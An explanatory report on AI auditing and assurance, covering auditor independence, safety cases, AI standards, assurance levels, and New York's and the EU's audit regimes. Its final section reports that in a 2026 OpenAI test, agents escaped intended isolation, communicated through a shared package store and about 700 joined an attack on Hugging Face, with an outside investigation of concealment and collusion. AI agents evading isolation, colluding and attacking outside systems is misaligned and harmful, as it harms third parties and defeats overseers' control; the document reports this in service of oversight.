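AI auditing can also learn from financial auditing's failures. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's largest accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore end up auditing work it had helped design, and it risked losing a large consulting business if it upset Enron.

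The ethical code behind ISAE 3000 lists both dangers, as threats of self-review and self-interest, and requires auditors to be independent in mind and in appearance. But ISAE 3000 still lets the company being examined hire the auditor. Brown would rather not reopen questions about independence that the profession has already addressed. Brundage and colleagues are less satisfied with the profession's answer, because letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

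Some of their proposals would limit the damage while companies continue to pay for their audits. The fee should not depend on the result, and audit firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Lead auditors should not directly hold shares in the company, and other members of the team should disclose theirs. The rule is weaker for the rest of the team because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it.

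They also want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client for a material part of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. If all its clients paid the same, a firm would need at least 7 of them to keep each below 15 per cent, and 11 to keep each below 10 per cent. That seems manageable for auditors of hiring software, but it would be difficult for a firm that audits only frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher. Firms could also take on other kinds of clients, although this would make them less specialised.

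Other proposals would change who pays. The money could come from insurers, from business customers in high-stakes sectors, from a common pool that a regulator distributes, or from an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to cover. If rejected applicants rarely find out why the hiring model rejected them, and so rarely sue, the insurer has little reason to pay for a thorough bias audit. A levy would avoid this problem if a regulator chose the auditor and cared about the applicants.

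Evidence on how well these arrangements work is limited, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular one. They wanted progress towards alternatives to client-paid audits by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much further around that model.

### Auditing the auditors

After Enron and other scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of publicly traded companies and inspect their work. The PCAOB's inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking, which suggests that inspection can reveal poor audits but doesn't necessarily prevent them. The public tends to believe a clean audit rules out fraud, but an auditor promises only reasonable assurance.

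Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit that could pay higher salaries than a government agency. Governments would give final approval to its standards. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To keep either industry from controlling it, many of its board members would come from outside AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled it. Since legislation may take years, Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to start funding public assessments of audit quality now.

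One inspection method they suggest is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would provide the missing evidence on whether two auditors of the same system reach the same conclusion. It could also start to provide numbers for the audit risk model. If second auditors found material faults in 10 of 100 systems that the first auditors had cleared, and inspectors confirmed those faults, at least 10 per cent of the clean reports would have been wrong. The true figure could be higher if the first and second auditors tended to miss the same faults.

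## What can AI auditing take from software and safety engineering?

Financial auditors have rules about roles, criteria and risk, but few methods for checking whether software works. Software engineers have many such methods, and engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear plants also have a way to combine the results into an argument that a system is safe.

### Building the product right

The engineering association IEEE (2008) defines five kinds of software review in its standard 1028, including the audit. In an audit, auditors from outside the organisation that developed the software check it, its documents or the process behind it against a specification, contract, regulation or other requirement.

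IEEE compares the standard to a subroutine, a piece of code that other programs call. The "caller" supplies the requirements, and the auditors return a list of anomalies for the caller to deal with. The standard does not cover whether an audit is necessary or what anyone does with the result. For the hiring model, the auditors could check that the software rejects everyone below the cut-off and logs each decision. If the specification doesn't mention selection rates, a ratio of 0.70 between them is not an anomaly. IEEE made the standard inactive in November 2019, but Raji and colleagues still applied IEEE's definition of an audit to AI.

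Engineers check more than conformance. NASA's *IV&V Overview* explains verification as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?" (Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more loosely, for confirming any claim.) For the hiring model, verification means checking it against its requirements, and validation means finding out whether a model that meets them picks suitable people and treats applicants acceptably.

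In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026) retells a case of software that failed at validation. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. One occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The system engineers had meant variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers had understood the phrase to mean software values such as the valve setting. The computer left the valve setting unchanged, and the reactor overheated. The software would have passed a test based on the programmers' reading of the requirement.

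Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. The requirements were at fault. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. AI developers have nothing like aviation's record on verification, so an AI auditor needs to check both the requirements and whether the system meets them.

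NASA also notes that IEEE divides independence into technical, managerial and financial independence. This division is more useful than asking only whether an auditor is "independent", because an auditor of the hiring model could form their own view of the problem and choose their own tests while still depending on the software company for money.

### More scrutiny, same product

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, grades evaluations by Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. According to the introductory paper *Common Criteria*, buyers can specify the security functions they want and choose the level separately. The level describes how carefully the company developed the product and how rigorously the evaluators examined it. The University of Texas lecture notes *Common Criteria Evaluations* warn that a certificate does not mean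 the product is suitable or secure. According to the notes, an EAL2 evaluation costs $100,000 to $170,000 and takes four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation costs $300,000 to $750,000 and takes one to two years. From EAL5 upwards, the developer must have used formal mathematical methods in the design.

Suppose one maker of hiring software has only its password system evaluated, at EAL4, and a rival has its passwords, encryption and access logs evaluated at EAL2. The rival's product may well be safer despite its lower level. A common set of requirements makes separate evaluations comparable, as ISO intends, if readers compare the functions evaluated as well as the levels. The same caution applies to the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade confidence in an audit's conclusions, not the company's safety.

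### A safety case for the hiring model

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The more general term is assurance case, because the same method works for security or fairness. A safety case comes at the end of a longer process, which Bloomfield and Rushby divide into eight steps. Their example is an autopilot, and the right-hand column applies the steps to the hiring model.

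| Step | Autopilot | Hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Aircraft, weather, sensors, crew | Applicants, jobs, recruiters |
| 2. System requirements | Hold the altitude within a range | Shortlist people who can do the job |
| 3. Hazard analysis | The nose pitches down without a command | The model rejects suitable women more often than suitable men |
| 4. Safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | A selection ratio of at least 0.80 |
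| 5. Requirements validation | Check that step 4 deals with every hazard | The same |
| 6. System specification | How the autopilot works | Largely missing, because the model learned its scoring from data |
| 7. Verification | Code reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that all this is enough | The same |

Suppose the software company retrains its model and wants to sell the new version to a retailer. Its top claim is that the model, at the recommended cut-off, is fair enough between men and women to shortlist applicants for the retailer's sales jobs. Three claims support it:

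| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The selection ratio is at least 0.80 | In a test on 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the model selected 36 and 34 per cent, a ratio of 0.94 (plausible values 0.87 to 1.03) |
| Changing only an applicant's sex alters fewer than 1 decision in 100 | No differences in 300 random pairs of applications |
| The retailer uses the version that the company tested | Deployment records and a digital fingerprint of the model file |

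Bloomfield and Rushby expect each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must also be true. This usually requires a side-claim, which here is that the three supporting claims cover every important way the model could be unfair between men and women at this retailer.

They also separate a measurement from the useful claim drawn from it. The company measured a ratio of 0.94 on 4,000 test applicants, but the useful claim is about the retailer's applicants. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, and there can be one in the step from the measurement to the claim. Suppose most of the test applicants were recent graduates, few of whom had taken a career break, whereas many of the retailer's applicants are returning to work after one. If the model gives lower scores to people with career breaks, the ratio for the retailer's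 applicants could be much lower than 0.94.

The company answers by running the model on last year's applications to the retailer, from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The model selects 35 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.91, with plausible values from 0.81 to 1.03. That is just enough to refute the defeater. If the model had selected 30 per cent of the women, the lowest plausible value would have been about 0.76 and the doubt would have remained.

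Next year's applicants may be different again. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished only when nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgement. For a hiring model, such information is easy to imagine. But they also allow a developer to accept some defeaters as residual risks, so the company could record the possible change in applicants as one and commit to recalculating the ratio every quarter.

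### Keeping a record of doubts

An auditor who reads the case a year later needs to know who raised the doubt about career breaks and why the company considered it settled. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) find that engineers often record defeaters poorly and inconsistently. They derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater from a review of 46 papers and their own experience of building safety cases. Their standard card records who raised the defeater, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the developers dealt with it.

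For the career-break defeater, the card would name the tester and their expertise, the model version, the group of applicants affected, the new test and the remaining risk. Gohar and colleagues also want it to preserve rebuttals and rejected arguments, because an auditor can learn as much from these as from the accepted ones. Otherwise a company could game an audit by listing a few easy objections and answering them all. The idea is sensible but barely tested, since Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the cards on two systems and leave user studies for later.

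More documentation does not always make a safety case better. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) argues that safety cases are drifting towards producing documents, and that automation could make this worse. An AI tool can write a fluent, consistent case that nobody at the company really understands. Reviewers may not notice, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

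Bloomfield proposes two additions. An Understanding Basis would justify the claim that the people involved understand enough for the decision. Each of them would also write a Personal Understanding Statement, setting out their own grasp of the system for others to challenge. The retailer's head of recruitment, for example, might have to explain why the ratio could fall next year. Both proposals are still work in progress. A company could presumably get an AI tool to write the statements too, so an auditor would do better to question people in person.

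### Where the analogy breaks

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance might address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques, or fail to communicate its claims to the public. On the first of these, they criticised the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit for concentrating on catastrophic misuse of future systems. Ordinary AI that is merely "good enough" could also do great damage through unemployment, poor work and mistrust, even without malicious users. Small harms can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

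The second problem arises at steps 6 and 7 of the table. Engineers usually verify a system by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible when the system has learned its behaviour from data. Raji and colleagues make a related point about traceability, the aerospace practice of linking each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. It is hard to link a safety requirement to particular weights in a model. General-purpose models add difficulties at steps 1 to 5, because their developers don't know where customers will use them.

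Without that understanding, assurance relies on tests and on attempts to break the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby say give very low confidence. The standard for critical aircraft systems is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the same calculation as for the hiring software's crashes, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need about 34 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) therefore argues that testing alone is insufficient when the stakes require very high confidence.

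Shaw goes further and argues that the statistical basis of machine learning cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. The objection is serious where a single failure is a disaster. It matters less for the four-fifths rule, because a selection ratio is a statistic and a few thousand applicants can be enough to estimate it.

Engineers can sometimes get around a component they don't understand by adding a guard, a simpler and well-tested component that checks its outputs. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby therefore urge focusing on the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in a chemical plant, where a guard can shut the process down if the pressure reaches a set limit. In hiring, no simple check can show whether one rejected applicant deserved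 an interview. A guard could still suspend the hiring model if the ratio over its last few thousand decisions fell too low, but by then many people would have lost their chance of an interview.

Like AI systems, ordinary software lacks a complete specification. Shaw points out that software specifications keep changing and that clients often leave out things they consider obvious. She proposes supplementing specifications with "credentials", which record an attribute, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. The hiring model would have one credential for the required ratio of 0.80, another for the 0.94 from the company's test and a third for the 0.91 on the retailer's past applicants. An auditor could then see which figures are requirements and which are findings, and add new credentials without rewriting the rest.

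Changes made after a system has been checked are also an old problem in software, and AI makes it worse. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. According to Shaw, the company had validated its code in February and regarded the new file as mere data. Much of a learned model's behaviour comes from data, so retraining can change almost everything about it while the code stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

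A safety case helps here because it shows which evidence each claim depends on. If the company retrains the hiring model, all three supporting claims need new evidence. If the retailer starts using the same model to hire warehouse staff, the evidence about the model's identity still holds, but the test on past sales applicants no longer resolves the defeater.

### Arguing and judging

The engineer who builds a safety case has to argue that the system is safe. The auditor judges the argument and can reject it without showing that the system is dangerous. In terms of the hypothesis test, the burden of proof is on the company. In a newspaper's investigation of the hiring model, by contrast, the journalists have to demonstrate a fault.

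An auditor judging the retailer's case has to look for gaps in the argument as well as check the numbers. Suppose the test included 100 women over 50 and the model rejected all of them. It could still have selected 34 per cent of women overall, and all three claims could still be true, but the side-claim that they cover every important kind of unfairness would be false. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, and recommend counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. An auditor might also list possible defeaters before reading the company's list, so as not to consider only the doubts it has already answered.

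An auditor who has found the gap will be tempted to help fill it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) favour such help in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They contrast audits, which they see as retrospective and punitive, with constructive assurance, in which outsiders work with a system's developers and users throughout its life. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the method is usable and uncovers problems specific to each system.

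An auditor who helps a company with its argument probably makes the company's systems better, but this creates the same self-review threat as Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron. The simplest solution is for one firm to help with the argument and another to judge it.

### An engineering discipline by argument

Software engineers also had to argue for their status. The organisers of a 1968 NATO conference chose the phrase "software engineering" partly to provoke, because software production then had little of the theory and established practice of other engineering. In 1990 Shaw compared the field with older branches of engineering and judged that it was not yet a true engineering discipline, though it could become one. Shaw defined software engineering, by analogy with those branches, as creating practical, cost-effective solutions by applying the best-systematised knowledge available.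 On this definition, practitioners need a body of knowledge that lets them handle routine problems without inventing a new method each time, and a name, a degree and a professional association are not enough.

In her 2026 keynote to a software engineering conference, Shaw was still telling the audience to "act like engineers". She complained that the field has many assurance techniques but no consistent descriptions for comparing them. She wants a "field guide" that lists what each technique tests, what skill and information it requires, what it costs, and how much confidence it gives. Engineers could then choose the cheapest combination that provides the required confidence. Software engineering has had its own courses and conferences for decades, so it easily meets the test of training and venues, but its engineers still can't make that choice systematically.

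## What do assurance standards settle, and what do they leave open?

AI auditors have a growing number of standards, but most govern companies and certifiers, and few specify how to test a model. Auditors have no field guide of the kind Shaw wants.

### What each standard governs

ISO develops its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The best-known one, ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It requires them to have a management system, which means they must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit themselves and correct problems. They must also assess how their AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies.

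Certifiers have their own standard, 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in July. It covers their impartiality, their auditors' competence, the length of an audit and the checks they make after issuing a certificate. *BS ISO/IEC 42006*, from the British standards body BSI (2025), explains that this certification market is new and its auditors need specific competence criteria.

Standards for testing are less complete. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* recommends two existing documents on evaluating performance and mentions work on others, such as on detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The consortium, an industry group, knows of no widely adopted standard for keeping a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed also used the AI Risk Management Framework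 from NIST, the US standards agency, although it is guidance rather than a formal standard.

| Document | What it governs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published in December 2023; adopted unchanged as a European standard in March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify against 42001 | Published in July 2025 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management at providers of high-risk AI | Applicable in the EU since October 2026 |
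| prEN 18228 | AI risk management | A draft for consultation in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 4213 and 29119-11 | Testing and measuring performance | Published |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Managing AI risks in general | Guidance from 2023 |

EN 18286 has the most legal weight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the EU's AI Act. It covers the quality management that the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI, which includes hiring software. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so in terms of the hypothesis test, the burden of proof moves to the regulator.

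Like 42001, however, EN 18286 is about how a company works. The European standard on risk management was still a draft in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, has the Act taking full effect in 2028.

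### A certified company with a biased model

If the software company from the hiring example wants a 42001 certificate, it can choose what the certificate covers. The AIQI Consortium notes that a single department may be enough. Even a new business that is not yet fully operational may qualify if its procedures are in place.

The company also sets its own objectives and its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Suppose it sells only where no law sets a minimum selection ratio, and decides that any ratio above 0.65 is acceptable if a manager reviews it every year. It tests the model, finds a ratio of 0.70, records this in its impact assessment and schedules the next review. The certifier might question the limit of 0.65, but 42001 contains no figure to replace it, and the company would get the same certificate as a rival whose model has a ratio of 0.95.

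Brown also points out that a company can have excellent governance documents and a biased hiring model, and that an audit of its management system will not catch the bias.

A certificate could still be weak evidence about the model, since well-run companies may build better ones. Suppose 30 out of 100 hiring models fall short of the four-fifths rule. The companies behind them get certified 60 per cent of the time, and the other companies 70 per cent of the time. That makes 18 + 49 = 67 certificates, and the share of certified companies with a failing model is

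18 / 67 = 27 per cent.

With these invented figures, the certificate lowers a buyer's estimate of the risk from 30 to 27 per cent. To lower it to 10 per cent, certifiers would have to turn away more than four-fifths of the companies with failing models, which they could hardly do without testing the models.

The certificate is also useful because an auditor who visits a certified company should find an impact assessment, a person responsible for each task and a record of past corrections. Brown therefore wants certification for governance and a separate engagement, under a standard such as ISAE 3000, for claims about a particular system.

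### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has looked. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates, given below, very uncertain.

| Level | Access and scope | Duration and cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company states about itself |
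| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to one or more systems; samples of training logs, incident records, safety cases, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | That the areas not sampled resemble those sampled, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
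| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, although it includes the probabilities behind the model's outputs, which Casper and colleagues would count as grey-box. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system reliably assists with novel cyberattacks. This resembles limited assurance in accounting. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

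At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, check that the model they tested is the one customers use, and ask staff whether they follow the written policies. They can catch a company that reports only its best results, but they would probably miss a secret training run.

An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company, and someone other than the company has to pay for it. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

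The levels leave the choice of criteria largely open. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against their own policies, the law and industry best practice, but they note that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. Most only require a company to have some kind of safety policy. An AAL-4 audit could therefore establish with almost complete certainty that a company follows its policy, even if that policy is weak.

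### Why the top two levels were out of reach

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is completeness, which requires the auditor to know that the company has left out nothing important. That is hard to know when an employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

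One partial solution is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the uses it can document. Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI chips for a year and the auditors can account for 97 per cent of their work. Any secret training run could then have used at most 3,000 chip-years. But removing the safeguards from an existing model might take only 100 chips for a week, or about 2 chip-years. To detect this from the totals alone, the auditors would have to account for about 99.998 per cent of the work. Brundage and colleagues therefore also suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers.

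Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Arms-control inspectors face the same problem. Secure hardware can let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but trials had covered only small models that were not in commercial use.

Even complete audit findings can go out of date immediately, so the top assurance levels need continuous monitoring. Auditors could work permanently inside the company, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. A "data diode", a device that lets information travel in only one direction, could also let outsiders check whether a data centre was still running the audited model, without letting them send it commands.

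Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon, but they marked both dates as uncertain. They also expected that auditors would eventually have to rule out deception by AI systems as well as by people.

### Certifying the auditors

Certifying an auditor recognises one person's competence, while accrediting an organisation recognises its competence to audit or certify others. Companies also call products "certified", and the public is easily confused. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they go on sale.

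The British government wants to build an AI assurance profession. Brown reports that its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, from September 2025, committed £11 million through an innovation fund and set up a consortium to lay the groundwork, including a code of ethics and a skills framework. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which already accredits medical laboratories, should accredit AI assurance firms too.

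Individuals can already choose from several certificates. Brown's own firm, BABL AI, certifies AI and algorithm auditors, and so does ForHumanity. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers the AAIA certificate. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers AIGP, which covers AI governance and is aimed more at people working inside companies. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training.

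It is unclear how much a client can learn from these certificates. One interviewee who works on certification told Groves and colleagues that some imply real capability and others "just look nice", and that it is hard to know which are which. Experienced auditors may not bother to get one, so a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. Someone with a general certificate might also approve a medical or financial system without understanding the risks specific to that sector.

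Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and would train academic researchers to increase the supply of auditors. Both ideas are sensible. A good test of any certificate would be to give certified and uncertified auditors the same models with planted faults and count the faults each group finds.

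### Comparable, narrow or out of date

Supporters of common standards argue that audits are hard to compare without them. If two auditors use the same standard, they know what to look for, companies know what to provide, and buyers can see which system did better. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees added that an external standard helps auditors show that their findings are objective.

By this argument, ISO/IEC 42001 is a disappointing standard. Interviewees found it so vague that two auditors working in finance could interpret it differently. One drew a comparison with building codes, which eventually defined exactly what counts as triple-pane glass. Another suggested templates for common uses of AI, such as hiring.

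A template for hiring audits could specify the formula, the cut-off and the minimum number of applicants, and two auditors who followed it should get similar ratios. The objection is that auditors would then check little beyond what the template lists. If it required separate ratios for sex and race, a model that rejected every black woman and every white man could pass both tests. Companies would also have a reason to tune their models to the template. Brundage and colleagues link this danger to Goodhart's law, the idea that people who have to meet a target will pursue the measure at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. A short set of compulsory tests, with room for others, would probably keep most of the comparability, although only the compulsory results would be comparable.

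*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that fixed standards are insufficient and can even do harm, because they go out of date quickly and many inconsistent ones compete. In early 2023, for example, programs such as AutoGPT began to chain a language model's outputs into multi-step plans, a use that nobody had tested for when auditing the model. Test questions can also leak. OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Such access can make a score misleading even if the company never trains on them.

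Manheim and colleagues also think that standards written by the industry lack credibility. They propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent independent body that would keep revising the standards for how auditors work. The board would have auditors examine both the finished model and how the company developed it. It would also encourage a culture in which staff take safety seriously. Aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines all have independent bodies with a comparable role.

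Europe's experience supports part of this diagnosis. To speed up its work on AI, CEN-CENELEC decided in 2025 that a draft could skip the formal vote if its consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how organisations develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

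A new board would face the same conflict between speed and consultation. Its independence is not guaranteed either, and Manheim and colleagues themselves cite the pharmaceutical industry as a warning that companies can capture their regulators. Frequent revision would also reduce the comparability that standards are supposed to provide. If the board changed the hiring template in June, a buyer could not directly compare a model that passed in March with one that passed in September, and might not notice the problem unless both reports named the template version.

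## What have audits delivered in practice?

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023. The European Union has required audits of large online platforms for nearly as long, while audits of frontier AI companies are only beginning.

### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

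The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The city's rules also require ratios for combinations such as black women, so the audit would catch a model that rejected every black woman and every white man. If a tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

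The hiring model from the earlier example produces a score and a decision, and the two can give different ratios. Suppose 275 of the 500 men and 225 of the 500 women score above the median:

| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Above the cut-off | 40% | 28% | 0.70 |

An employer could publish the first ratio while rejecting applicants at the second. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also don't specify whether to audit the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or part of that process. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) adds that the law doesn't require the employer to act on the ratio, whatever it is.

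Few employers have published an audit under New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so one with no posted audit may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

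It also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.80, which might mean that hiring tools are mostly fair by this measure, or that employers with low ratios didn't publish theirs. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools, and 30 of those employers have ratios below 0.80. If 14 of the other 70 publish their audits but only one of the 30 does, then 14 of the 15 public audits will show ratios above 0.80.

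The law was also meant to help job seekers. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes work with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

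This is a rare example of two bodies checking the same organisations. They disagreed widely on whether employers had followed the law's rules, which is much easier to judge than whether a model is fair. However, the 17 cases are only potential violations, and some of the employers may have had no duty to publish anything. The department has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

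### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Brown reports that the rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels in ISAE 3000.

Auditors can achieve reasonable assurance when the question is whether something happened. According to Brown, most of the requirements involved questions of this kind, such as whether a platform had documented its systems adequately or followed its own stated policies.

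Other duties are much harder to audit. Platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights and democratic processes. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) notes that the law does not specify how to assess the algorithms involved. Auditors therefore had to work out what counted as a diligent assessment. According to Brown, each firm drew criteria from the text of the law and added its own standard for what was enough to meet them.

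Suppose two platforms recommend videos to teenagers. One platform's auditor might be satisfied if the platform had written down the risk of recommending self-harm videos and put someone in charge of it. The other platform's auditor might expect it to have run test accounts and measured how often such videos appeared. Both auditors could give a positive opinion with reasonable assurance, though only the second platform would have measured the problem.

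This makes the findings hard to compare. If one platform received five negative conclusions and another received one, the first might have worse practices or a stricter auditor. A platform that changed auditors could also appear to improve without changing its practices. The common level of assurance doesn't make the findings comparable, because the criteria differ.

Terzis and colleagues, writing before platforms had published the first audit reports, warned that traditional audit firms might eliminate ambitious methods through standardisation, and that subcontracting and tight timelines might weaken them. Brown, whose firm lobbied for the rules, later judged them more favourably. The two accounts are fairly close on the facts, since both describe large firms applying familiar procedures to a subject that those procedures only partly fit.

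The Act also lets independent researchers vetted by regulators request platform data to study systemic risks, and they could measure the behaviour that audit firms struggled to judge. Unlike New York's law, the Act requires a platform whose audit opinion is not fully positive to explain within a month how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so.

### Six days at OpenAI

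In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. They had agreed on seven questions:

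1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

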